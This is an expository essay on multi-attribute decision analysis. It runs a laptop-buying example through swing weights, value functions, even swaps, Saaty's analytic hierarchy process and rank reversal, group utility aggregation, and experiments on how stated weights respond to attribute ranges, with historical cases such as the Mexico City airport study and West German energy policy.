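When an objective is hard to measure, the analyst uses a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with what people care about. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976) describes a study of where to put nuclear power stations on the New England coast. Its four attributes were cost, capacity, the number of people living within fifteen miles and the temperature of the water released after cooling. Water temperature is a proxy for harm to fish, so anyone who gives it a weight also has to guess how many fish the warm water will kill.

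The analyst also sets the worst and best levels of each attribute. These can be the extremes among the available options, or slightly wider so that an option added later will fit. Suppose a freelance translator is choosing between laptops A, B and C but is still looking at others. He settles on $700 to $1,500 for price, 6 to 16 hours for battery life and 1.0 to 2.2 kg for mass. Much wider ranges would make him think about laptops he would never buy.

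### Testing independence and drawing the scales

Before adding up any scores, the analyst checks that the translator's preferences allow it. She describes two 1.0 kg laptops, one that costs $900 and runs for 8 hours and another that runs for 12 hours, and raises the price of the second until he is indifferent between them, say at $1,092. She then tells him that both laptops weigh 2.2 kg. If he is still indifferent, his tradeoff between price and battery life doesn't seem to depend on mass. The commuter who would pay more for battery life on a light laptop would fail this test. She repeats the test for price and mass at different battery lives, and for battery life and mass at different prices. No interview can cover every combination of levels, so it makes sense to test the extremes, where any dependence is likely to be largest.

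Verifying general features of a decision maker's preferences first saves work later in the interview. Keeney (1972) did this with a blood-bank nurse in *Illustrated Procedure for Assessing Multiattributed Utility Functions*, which reduced the rest of the assessment to a manageable size. The nurse had a liberal arts degree but no scientific training, yet Keeney felt that the interview went very smoothly. He came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

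The analyst next assesses the component value functions. To find the midpoint for battery life, she can ask the translator for the number of hours x at which he would pay as much to go from 6 to x as from x to 16. If he says 11, 11 hours scores 0.5. She can then split the two halves in the same way. If the answers are 8.5 and 13.5, the scale is a straight line. The student who valued her early hours more would have given a midpoint below 11. Suppose the translator's scales for price and mass are also straight lines.

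The analyst could instead ask him which improvement feels bigger, 6 to 11 hours or 11 to 16. This is easier to answer, but it measures strength of preference and doesn't involve giving anything up. A value function that only ranks laptops doesn't measure strength of preference, so the analyst has to assume that his answers match his tradeoffs. Smith and Dyer believe that many decision analysts don't understand or appreciate the role of such assumptions.

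If the outcomes are uncertain, the questions have to involve gambles. The laptops' specifications are known, so the translator can skip these questions.

### Swing weights and the scored laptops

To set the weights by a method called swing weighting, the analyst asks the translator to imagine a laptop that is worst on everything ($1,500, 6 hours and 2.2 kg) and to say which attribute he would most like to move to its best level. He chooses price, so the swing from $1,500 to $700 gets 100 points. He says that going from 6 to 16 hours would be 60% as valuable and going from 2.2 to 1.0 kg 40% as valuable, so these swings get 60 and 40 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

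| Laptop | Price (weight 0.5) | Battery life (0.3) | Mass (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $780, 8 hours, 1.96 kg | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B: $1,100, 14 hours, 1.6 kg | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| C: $1,420, 12 hours, 1.06 kg | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

B's price, for example, is halfway along the range, so it scores 0.50. B's total is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.59, the highest of the three.

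The analyst can also get the weights from indifference judgments instead of points. She asks the decision maker what price would make a 6-hour laptop as good as a 16-hour laptop that costs $1,500, if they have the same mass. Suppose he says $1,020. The 16-hour laptop gets the full battery weight and nothing for price. The 6-hour laptop gets nothing for battery life and (1,500 − 1,020)/800 = 0.6 of the price weight. The two laptops are equally good, so the battery weight is 0.6 times the price weight. If a price cut from $1,500 to $1,180 would exactly make up for a mass of 2.2 kg instead of 1.0 kg, the mass weight is 0.4 times the price weight. The three weights must add up to 1, so they are again 0.5 for price, 0.3 for battery life and 0.2 for mass.

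For a utility function, the analyst can go back to gambles between the best and worst laptops. She asks the translator what chance of getting the best laptop would make the gamble as good as getting, for sure, a laptop with the best price but the worst battery life and mass. That probability is the scaling constant for price, and it should be 0.5 if the additive form also holds for the translator's preferences among gambles.

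### Putting the answers back to the buyer

The translator's ratings imply dollar values for battery life and weight, though he never stated any. Ten hours of battery life add 0.3 to a laptop's score, so one hour adds 0.03. An $800 price cut adds 0.5, so each dollar adds 0.000625. An hour of battery life is therefore worth 0.03 / 0.000625 = $48. Similarly, making the laptop 100 grams lighter is worth about $27.

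The analyst checks these figures by asking him whether he would really pay $48 more for a laptop that runs one hour longer. If he says he would pay at most $30, he has contradicted his own ratings. Arithmetic can't show which answer is right, so she shows him both and asks him to think again. The difference affects which laptop he should buy. At $30 an hour, B's six extra hours are worth $180 and its lower mass is worth $96. The total of $276 is less than the extra $320 that B costs, so he should buy A.

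She can also ask him to choose between two laptops that should be nearly tied. Suppose both weigh 1.6 kg, but one costs $900 and runs for 8 hours while the other costs $1,100 and runs for 12. If he values battery life at $48 an hour, he should narrowly prefer the cheaper one, since the four extra hours are worth $192 to him and cost $200. If he firmly prefers the more expensive one, an hour is worth more than $50 to him. Checks like these became more important after experiments found systematic biases in people's answers.

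The last step is to vary the weights. Let w be the weight on price, and keep battery life and mass in their original ratio of 3 to 2, so that their weights are 0.6(1 − w) and 0.4(1 − w). The totals are then

A = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.70w

B = 0.5w + 0.68(1 − w) = 0.68 − 0.18w

C = 0.1w + 0.74(1 − w) = 0.74 − 0.64w.

A and B are tied when 0.88w = 0.48, so A overtakes B once the price weight passes about 0.545. C wins only if the weight is below about 0.13, which would mean that an hour of battery life is worth more than $320. The translator can therefore rule out C, but a small change in the weights could reverse his preference for B over A. If he had given the two smaller swings 50 and 33 points instead of 60 and 40, A and B would have been almost exactly tied, and few people can be sure that they mean 60 and not 50. But B's lead of 0.04 over A is worth only $64 to him, so choosing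 the wrong one would probably matter little.

### Why a weight means nothing without its range

The translator's weight of 0.3 on battery life describes the value of going from 6 to 16 hours, compared with $800 and 1.2 kg. If the analyst had used only the ranges spanned by A, B and C, the swings would have been $640, 6 hours and 0.90 kg. The translator values these at $640, $288 and $240, so the weights would have been 0.548, 0.247 and 0.205. The price weight would have risen above 0.545, even though he cares no more about money than before. B would still beat A by $64, and the price weight at which A overtakes B would have risen from 0.545 to about 0.59.

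The more dangerous mistake is to change the range and keep the weights. Suppose the shop adds a $2,300 laptop and the analyst stretches the price scale to cover $700 to $2,300 without asking any more questions. The old weight of 0.5 now applies to a range of $1,600, so the implied value of an hour of battery life doubles to $96. A's total becomes 0.575, B's 0.715 and C's 0.645, which moves C from last place to second among the original three. The analyst should have asked again about the larger price swing. The decision maker's tastes haven't changed, so he would have given that swing 200 points against 60 and 40, and an hour would still have been worth $48.

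*Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns that when the weights in a weighted average are held constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, therefore uses swing weighting, which accounts for both the relative importance of each criterion and how much the best and worst options differ on it.

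### Mexico City's airports, 1971

An early full application was a study by Mexico's Ministry of Public Works, which had to advise the president on how to develop the capital's airports for the rest of the century. *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) describes the study, which the ministry ran in the summer of 1971. Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville of MIT served as consultants and spent a total of 50 man-days on it.

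The options were different ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights between sites around the city. The team compared them on six attributes:

- cost
- capacity
- access time
- safety
- noise
- social disruption.

Nobody could know how these would turn out over three decades, so the team estimated probabilities for them and needed a utility function, not just a value function. According to Keeney, the preferences came from one person, Mexico's Director of Airports. People living under the flight paths also had a stake in the decision, which raises the separate problem of combining several people's preferences.

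The team then built a second model of how the government should proceed. It covered less tangible matters, including political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course. Keeney says that this work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear.

After Raiffa died in 2016, his former student Sandford Borins recalled that the ministry had wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango, forty kilometers to the north. Raiffa recommended upgrading the old airport before making such a huge and irreversible commitment. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented development, and the expropriation ended in 2001. By 2016 the old airport was handling nearly 40 million passengers a year and had run out of capacity, and the government was planning a replacement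 at Texcoco, which is closer to the city than Zumpango.

Borins calls Raiffa's thinking prescient, and the advice to keep options open looks good in hindsight, but that is little evidence that the utility function was accurate. A sensible planner might have given the same advice without one, and we can't tell from the outcome whether the director's answers about noise and access time reflected what he wanted.

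### Even swaps

A buyer without an analyst may not want to deal with ranges and weights. *Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 1998) offers a simpler method for comparing unlike things. According to Aalto University's *Smart Choices*, the user makes two options equal on one attribute and compensates for that change by adjusting another attribute. The equal attribute can then be ignored in the comparison.

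The translator could use this to compare B and C. C weighs 1.06 kg and B weighs 1.6 kg, so he imagines a version of C that weighs 1.6 kg and asks what price cut would exactly make up for the extra mass. The answer consistent with his swing ratings is $144. The new version of C costs $1,276, runs for 12 hours and weighs 1.6 kg. B weighs the same, costs $1,100 and runs for 14 hours, so it dominates the new version. He considers the new version exactly as good as the real C, so he can cross C off the list.

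He can rule out C with only a rough answer, such as "between $100 and $200," because B dominates the new version of C for any price cut up to $320. Giving a range is often easier than choosing a weight. In *Smart-Swaps*, Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2007) describe the method as an elimination process, because the user keeps making swaps and dropping dominated options until one is left.

Even swaps also work for people whose preferences don't fit the additive formula. The commuter who values battery life more on light laptops can make each swap at the actual mass of the laptop he is considering, so he doesn't have to assume the same tradeoff holds for a heavy one. But his answers apply only to these laptops. If ten more go on sale, he has to make a new round of swaps, whereas the translator, who already has weights, can score the new ones in a minute.

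### Saaty's ratios of importance

Thomas Saaty developed a rival method, the analytic hierarchy process, in the 1970s. Its users compare two attributes at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if price is twice as important as battery life, battery life is half as important as price.

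| | Price | Battery life | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Battery life | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A decision maker's judgments may be slightly inconsistent. Suppose he says that price is twice as important as battery life, battery life is twice as important as mass, and price is twice as important as mass. The first two judgments imply that price is four times as important as mass, which contradicts the third. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) defend allowing a little inconsistency on the grounds that real judgments contain some.

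To get weights from such a table, Saaty used its principal eigenvector. If the answers were perfectly consistent, each entry would be the ratio of two weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying the entries in a row by the corresponding weights and adding them up would then give n times that row's own weight, where n is the number of attributes. With slightly inconsistent answers, we look for weights that satisfy the same relationship with a slightly larger multiplier λ:

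Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼ = λwᵢ,

where aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j. For the translator, λ is about 3.05 instead of 3, and the weights are 0.49 for price, 0.31 for battery life and 0.20 for mass. The gap between λ and n also gives a consistency ratio, which is about 0.05 here. Users usually revise their answers if it is above 0.1.

He then compares the laptops in the same way on each attribute. Say he judges A's price to be twice as good as B's and four times as good as C's, which gives a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. In the original version of the method, the scores for each attribute add up to 1, so these become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the ratios for A, B and C are 1 to 4 to 2 on battery life and 1 to 2 to 4 on mass, the weighted totals are 0.35 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.27 for C, so B again ranks first.

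### Dyer's criticism and the replies

Now suppose the shop also sells B under a second brand name. The two machines are identical, so this shouldn't affect whether the translator prefers A or B. But the price ratios are now 4 to 2 to 1 to 2, which add up to 9, so A's price score falls from 4/7 to 4/9. On battery life the ratios add up to 11, so B's score falls from 4/7 to 4/11. The new totals are 0.269 for A and 0.266 for each copy of B, so A has moved into first place.

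This is called rank reversal. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example in 1983 that also used three criteria, three options and a copy of one of them. In the laptop version, B is strongest on battery life, so adding a second B increases the battery total more than the other totals. Each unit of battery life then counts for less relative to price, although the weights are unchanged.

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that the method's rankings are arbitrary because it assumes that users can set the weights on the higher levels of a hierarchy independently of those on the lower levels. For the translator, this means deciding that price is twice as important as battery life before anyone has said which prices and battery lives are involved, which is the same mistake as keeping the weights when the range changes. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining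 and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, show how to avoid rank reversals by linking the weights to how the scores are normalized, which is compatible with Dyer's diagnosis.

*Management Science* printed two replies in the same issue as Dyer's article, one by Saaty and one by Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas. The argument was still going on nineteen years later, when Saaty and colleagues opened their survey of the criticisms with Max Planck's remark that new truths triumph because their opponents eventually die.

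One of their replies is that rank reversal can be reasonable. They describe a woman who slightly prefers hat a to hat b until the clerk finds another hat identical to a. She may then buy b, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. This seems a fair description of some shoppers, but it depends on her wanting to be unique. The translator doesn't mind if other people own laptop B, so the hat example gives him no reason to switch to A.

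For people like him, Saaty and colleagues recommend the "ideal mode". Users divide each score by the best score on that attribute, so the best option gets 1, and they keep this scale when options are added. Adding a second B then doesn't change the other scores, and B stays ahead of A by about 0.66 to 0.62. Saaty and colleagues say that all the software they know of implements this mode. They also report that the original version, the ideal mode and utility functions produce the same ranking surprisingly often, except when there are copies or near copies. The ideal mode handles the example of the two brand names, so rank reversal from copies isn't a fair objection to every version of the method.

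Saaty and colleagues reply that their weights measure importance, and that critics wrongly treat them as scaling constants. This is partly right, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing ranges. If two laptops cost $780 and $800, a user will judge their prices to be about equally good, so price will barely affect the comparison however important it is. But "how many times as good is $780 as $1,100?" has a definite answer only once we know what price has no value at all. If that price is $1,500, then $780 is 1.8 times as good as $1,100, but if it is $2,300, the ratio is about 1.3. A user could reasonably give either answer, because the question doesn't specify which zero point to use for the weights.

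Saaty and colleagues also point to tests against known quantities. In one, about 30 people used the 1 to 9 scale to estimate how much of seven drinks Americans consume. They put coffee at 17.7% of the total (the true figure was 18%) and water at 32.7% (33%). Their estimate for wine was nearly double the true figure, at 1.9% instead of 1%. The estimates are impressive, but consumption has a natural zero, and everyone agrees on what it means to consume twice as much of one drink as another. Saaty and colleagues say that validation is much harder when judgments rest on feelings alone.

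Dyer wanted to keep the method and thought that combining it with multi-attribute utility theory would correct the flaw. For the translator, a small change to the question would correct much of it. The analyst could ask how many times as valuable it is to cut the price from $1,500 to $700 as to extend the battery life from 6 to 16 hours. Given his swing ratings, he should answer 100/60, or about 1.7.

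## Combining the tradeoffs of several people, 1955 to 1987

The translator answered the analyst's questions only for himself. Suppose he shares the laptop with his partner, a surveyor who carries it around building sites. She accepts his ranges and his straight-line scales, but her swing weights are 0.2 for price, 0.3 for battery life and 0.5 for mass.

| Laptop | Translator's score | Surveyor's score | Equal average |
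|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.445 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.590 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.675 | 0.548 |

Both of them prefer B to A, so they can rule out A. But he prefers B to C, and she prefers C to B. If these scores already describe what each of them wants, interviewing them again won't settle the disagreement. Somebody has to decide how large a gain for her would justify a given loss for him. Keeney makes the same point about power stations. They affect the people living nearby very differently from the city residents who use the electricity, so being fair to both requires tradeoffs among groups as well as among attributes.

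B wins if the two people count equally. If the surveyor instead counts for a share s and the translator for 1 − s, B still gets 0.59, since both gave it that score, and C gets 0.42(1 − s) + 0.675s = 0.42 + 0.255s. C therefore wins once the surveyor counts for more than two thirds, and A doesn't win at any share.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging scores is easy, but it needs some justification. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1951 that people's rankings alone are not enough. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet a few reasonable conditions, one of which is that nobody is a dictator. Rankings contain no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Utilities do, and the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons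 of Utility*, used them to derive a weighted sum. Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, lists three assumptions:

- each person's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions
- the group's preferences meet them too
- if every person is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

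where uᵢ is person i's utility and kᵢ is the weight on that person.

To see why, take two people. By the third assumption, the group's utility can depend only on theirs, so we can write it as f(u₁, u₂) and set f(0, 0) to 0. Suppose a coin, fair or biased, decides between two options. Each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two options, weighted by the coin's probabilities, and the group's expected utility is the average of its own utilities with the same weights. So applying f to the two people's averages must give the group's average, whatever the options and the coin, and only a function of the form k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ does that. These assumptions allow negative weights, which we can exclude by also assuming that the group never ranks an option lower because somebody likes it more.

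Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, reached the same formula by restating Arrow's conditions in terms of utilities instead of rankings. When every option's outcome is certain, any formula meets the new conditions if raising one person's utility never lowers the group's and at least two people count. When outcomes are uncertain and the group considers just each person's expected utility, the weighted sum is the only formula that meets them.

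The household can rely on these results only if its scores also represent how each person would choose between gambles, which the analyst never asked about.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An analyst might prefer to average the couple's weights and score each laptop once. Here this gives the same answer. The average weights are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so B gets 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.59, as before. The reason is that both people use the same component value functions. If wᵢ are his weights and zᵢ are hers, then

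½Σwᵢvᵢ + ½Σzᵢvᵢ = Σ½(wᵢ + zᵢ)vᵢ.

The shortcut can fail when the component functions differ. Suppose the surveyor notices little improvement until a laptop gets well below 1.6 kg, so she scores the masses of A, B and C at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.95. The translator still scores mass on a straight line, which gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. Her total for B falls to 0.49. Averaging the two people's totals now gives B 0.540 and C 0.548, so C ranks first.

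If an analyst averages the weights and separately averages the two mass scales, B gets a mass score of 0.4 and a total of 0.555, and appears to win. This is a mistake because the two scales count equally, although the surveyor's weight on mass is 0.5 and the translator's is only 0.2. If the surveyor's scale counts for five sevenths and the translator's for two sevenths, B's total is 0.540 again. Averaging the weights also goes wrong if the two people had different ranges in mind.

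### Adding a concern for fairness

Kirkwood thought Harsanyi's third assumption was stronger than it looks. Suppose a coin toss decides which laptops the translator and the surveyor each get. In one offer, either both get their ideal laptop (utility 1) or both get the worst one (utility 0). In the other, one gets the ideal laptop and the other gets the worst. Each person has a 50% chance of the ideal laptop either way and is indifferent between the offers, so the assumption requires the group to be indifferent too. But Keeney notes that a group might prefer the offer that treats both people alike.

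The offers have the same structure as the refurbished-laptop seller's coin toss, with two people in place of battery life and mass, so the same mathematics applies. Kirkwood worked this out in a doctoral thesis that Keeney supervised, and *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (Keeney and Kirkwood, 1975) presents theorems of this kind. The thesis assumes that when a gamble affects only one person, the group's preferences match that person's, and that the group's tradeoff between any two people's utilities doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is. The group's utility function is then either the weighted sum or the multiplicative form, which adds a term for the product of the two people's utilities.

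Suppose the constants are 0.2 for the translator and 0.5 for the surveyor, which leaves 0.3 for the product. B scores 0.517 and C scores 0.507, so they should buy B. A weighted sum with the same 2 to 5 ratio would give the surveyor 71% of the weight and rank C first. The product term favors B because B is equally good for both of them, while C is much better for the surveyor than for the translator.

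When outcomes are uncertain, this concern for fairness can lead the group to choose an offer that every member likes less. If both constants are 0.4, the offer in which exactly one person gets the ideal laptop has a group utility of 0.4. A 45% chance that both get it, and otherwise neither, has a group utility of 0.45. The group would therefore choose the 45% chance, although each member would rather have the 50% chance in the other offer. In the title of a 1974 working paper, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", which suggests he had little patience with departures from the sum. The problem doesn't arise when the specifications are known, because both formulas then give a higher group utility to any laptop that both people prefer.

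### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Both formulas require somebody to compare the two people's utilities. Kirkwood illustrates the difficulty with a host who has one pot and two guests. The guests rate drinks from 1 to 10. One gives coffee 6, tea 4 and hot chocolate 3, and the other gives coffee 6, tea 7 and hot chocolate 8. Coffee has the highest total. But one guest may give a 1 to a drink he would just about accept, while the other gives 1 to 3 only to drinks he would refuse. The same number then stands for different degrees of liking. The host can narrow the ambiguity by asking more questions, but Kirkwood argues that he can never remove it, so he eventually has to use his own judgment.

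In the household, a score of 0 means a 6-hour, 2.2 kg laptop for $1,500, and a score of 1 means a 16-hour, 1.0 kg laptop for $700. Averaging the scores equally assumes that this improvement matters as much to the translator as to the surveyor. Their answers imply that it is worth $1,600 to him and $4,000 to her. She would pay $340 to get C instead of B, and he would pay $272 to get B instead of C. If the household counted each person's dollars equally, the surveyor's scores would get 71% of the weight and C would win. Dollars aren't a neutral unit either. She may put a low weight on price because she earns more, in which case each dollar matters less to her.

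Another convention sets each person's least favorite of the three laptops to 0 and their favorite to 1. The totals are then 1.75 for B and 1.00 for C. But if the shop runs out of A, which neither of them was going to buy, B and C tie at 1.00. This violates Keeney's conditions, under which removing an option should not change how the group compares the others.

Many economists reject all such comparisons. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them, partly with Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. Kirkwood discusses a related proposal by Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz to treat each step that a person can distinguish as equally large for everyone. He doubts that this is fair when one person sorts options only into acceptable and unacceptable while another sees many gradations. Counting the steps would also be hard, because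 the analyst would have to ask each person to rank a very large number of options.

### Who sets the weights on people

Even if the host knew that the guests' numbers meant the same thing, he would still have to decide how much each guest should count. Kirkwood remarks that the host might look for a compromise between two good friends but follow one guest's wishes entirely if that guest were his employer. The constant kᵢ combines a judgment about how the guests' numbers compare with a judgment about how much each guest should count, so two people who agree on its value may have different reasons.

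Keeney distinguishes two ways of setting these constants. A "benevolent dictator" sets them from outside, as a parent might for two children. In a participatory group, the members have to agree on them. Keeney accepts that they sometimes can't, and then they can't use the model as intended.

The questions are much like those for attributes. Suppose a friend arbitrates between the translator and the surveyor. The friend first asks whether it would be better to have the surveyor at 1 and the translator at 0, or the reverse. If the friend prefers the former, the friend lowers the surveyor's utility until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at 0.5, then 0.5 times her constant equals his, so she gets two thirds of the weight and B and C are tied. Keeney admits that this is difficult, because the friend has to imagine what 0 and 1 mean to each person, but points out that groups often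 make such comparisons implicitly.

People who know how the analyst will combine their answers also have a reason to exaggerate. If the surveyor claims that her weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, her scores become 0.56 for B and 0.795 for C. The equal averages are then 0.575 and 0.608, and she gets C. The translator could respond by claiming weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which would put B ahead again, 0.56 to 0.54. His claimed weights would then imply that an hour of battery life is worth $23 to him instead of $48. Renn (1986), in *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate*, warns that averaging the public's weights encourages such exaggeration. He thought letting people choose only between fixed options would prevent it. That is true of a vote between two options, but with three or more, a voter can sometimes do better by voting for a second choice.

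### Objectives for West German energy policy

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by not calculating a group score. Keeney suggested that comparing the parties' utility functions could show where they agree, and perhaps lead to new options that they all like. In the New England power station study, the parties were environmentalists, utility companies, regulators and local groups. People who knew each group's interests stood in for it and provided the utility functions. Researchers have since used language models as stand-ins too.

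Researchers tried a more ambitious version in West Germany, where nuclear power had divided the country. In 1982 the federal research ministry asked a group at the Jülich nuclear research center to look for an energy policy that the public could accept. The group invited ten organizations to describe their values. A federation of citizens' environmental groups declined, but the other nine took part, including the Catholic and Protestant churches, the labor union federation, the federation of industries, a nature protection society and a manufacturer of power plants. Interviewers asked each organization's leading representatives about their fundamental values, arranged those values in a separate hierarchy for each organization, and then merged the nine hierarchies into one (Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt, 1987, *Structuring West Germany's energy objectives*).

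The industrialists' hierarchy covered costs, export markets and security of supply. The Catholic Church's included fear, apathy and the freedom of future generations to decide for themselves. Renn (1986), in *Decision Making in Energy Policies with Conflicting Interests*, reports that the combined list had more than 100 items, and that each organization agreed to respect the others' values as long as the others respected its own. Agreeing was easier because anyone could give an item a weight of zero. Politicians mostly accepted the list too, though one complained that it was too much.

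The organizations gave up nothing by agreeing on the list, so their agreement is little evidence of whether they would have compromised on a policy. Renn and his colleagues organized 24 groups of about 25 randomly chosen citizens to weight the main criteria. The citizens first spent four days learning about four energy scenarios, two with extensive nuclear power and two without. Most favored the more moderate scenarios, with a high priority on saving energy, and with nuclear power used only for demand that other sources couldn't meet. The researchers passed these results to policymakers as information, because Renn saw no legitimate way to merge different people's weights into a single weight for society. He also warned that publishing the tradeoffs behind a policy could be politically disastrous, especially if the policy traded health against economic benefits.

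Keeney, Renn and von Winterfeldt say that the combined list makes communication and constructive compromise easier. This is plausible, but the exercise had no comparison group that argued without such a list. A later German study, *Using Value-Focused Thinking and Multicriteria Decision Making to Evaluate Energy Transition Alternatives* (2020), went further by evaluating four options with each stakeholder's own preferences. It found, without comparing utilities between stakeholders, that eight of the eleven preferred the option with the most ambitious climate protection and the other three preferred closer integration with the European energy system.

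The translator and the surveyor could do the same by looking at each other's weights. He cares most about price and she about mass, so they might look for a laptop that costs the same as B but weighs less, even if its battery life is slightly shorter. One that costs $1,100, runs for 13 hours and weighs 1.3 kg would score 0.61 for him and 0.685 for her. Both would prefer it to their favorite among the original three, however much say each of them has in the decision. If no shop sells one, they still have to choose between B and C.

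## What experiments showed about stated weights, 1974 to 2008

The translator gave the same weights whether the analyst asked for points or for prices, but real people often don't. Starting in the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts ran experiments in which they asked people for the same tradeoff in two ways, or changed the question and checked whether the answer changed as it should.

### Choosing and matching

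An analyst can ask someone to choose between two options, or can leave out one number and ask what value would make the options equally good. Psychologists call the second task matching. Both tasks should give the same tradeoff. Someone who says that six more hours of battery life are worth $288 should take the longer-running laptop if it costs $250 more and refuse it if it costs $320 more.

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) found that people can make very different tradeoffs when they choose between two options than when they fill in a missing figure to make the options equally good. In one problem, about 600 people a year died on Israel's roads, and two safety programs were available. The first would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and the second would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% took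 the first program, which means paying an extra $43 million to prevent 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 for each. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and had to supply it. If someone answered, for example, that the first program would have to cost $40 million to be as good as the second, that implied they would prefer the second when the first cost $55 million. Only 4% gave a number implying that they preferred the first program.

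The most important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match, which is called the prominence effect. A likely reason is that a chooser can pick the option that is better on that attribute, which is easy to justify. That rule doesn't produce a number, so someone who is matching has to think about amounts.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports the same effect in ordinary purchases, where options differ in, for example, price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or named an equivalent sum of money. Results from rating scales fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (1999) argues that the difference comes from the goal of the task, because people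 give the most important attribute more weight when they try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal.

This complicates the analyst's check on the translator's $48 for an hour of battery life, in which the translator chose between two nearly tied laptops. Price is his most important attribute, so he might pick the cheaper laptop just because the task is a choice. Revising the $48 would then replace one method's answer with another's. Even swaps, by contrast, relies on matching, so it may give price less influence than the same buyer would give it in a shop.

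### Weights that don't follow the range

An attribute's weight has to change when its range does. Suppose the analyst narrows the translator's price range from $700–$1,500 to $780–$1,420, the range the three laptops span, and keeps the other two ranges the same. The price swing is now $640 instead of $800, so the translator should give it 80 points instead of 100. If he keeps his old weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the value of an hour of battery life falls from $48 to $38.40, although his taste has not changed. Laptop A's total rises from 0.55 to 0.60 while B's stays at 0.59, so he wrongly buys A.

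Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied attribute ranges to see whether people would adjust their weights. People did, but by less than the theory requires. The shortfall was larger when people directly stated ratios of importance than when a regression estimated the weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if the weights don't change and 1 if they change by the required amount. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their index values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

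How much people adjust their weights to attribute ranges depends heavily on how they are asked. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit tradeoffs. Fischer suggested that people take more account of ranges when they have to compare an improvement on one attribute with an improvement on another.

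To apply these figures to the translator, we can treat the index as the share of the required change that he makes. He should cut the price swing by 20 points. If he is asked directly about importance (0.12), he cuts it by about 2, and A still comes out ahead. With swing weighting (0.62), he cuts it by about 12, and B correctly comes out ahead. B overtakes A once he has made a fifth of the required change, so swing weighting is accurate enough in this case.

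Earlier studies had also found that weights hardly changed with the range of the alternatives. Levin, Kim and Corry (1976) asked college students to judge other students from their midterm and final grades, and the weight on each exam did not depend on how widely its grades varied. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, examined critics' complaint that importance weights ignore ranges and found it mostly correct. Stewart and Ely saw the same problem in judgments about pollution control and suspected that people were reporting general attitudes instead of specific tradeoffs. This seems true of many shoppers who say that price matters most to them.

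Monat's review also includes Beattie and Baron (1991), who found no effect of range in five of six experiments. This result fits the theory, because they inferred tradeoffs from people's judgments of whole options, and a tradeoff such as dollars per hour should stay the same when the range changes. Mellers and Cooke (1994) did find range effects in similar tasks, so judging whole options does not always prevent them.

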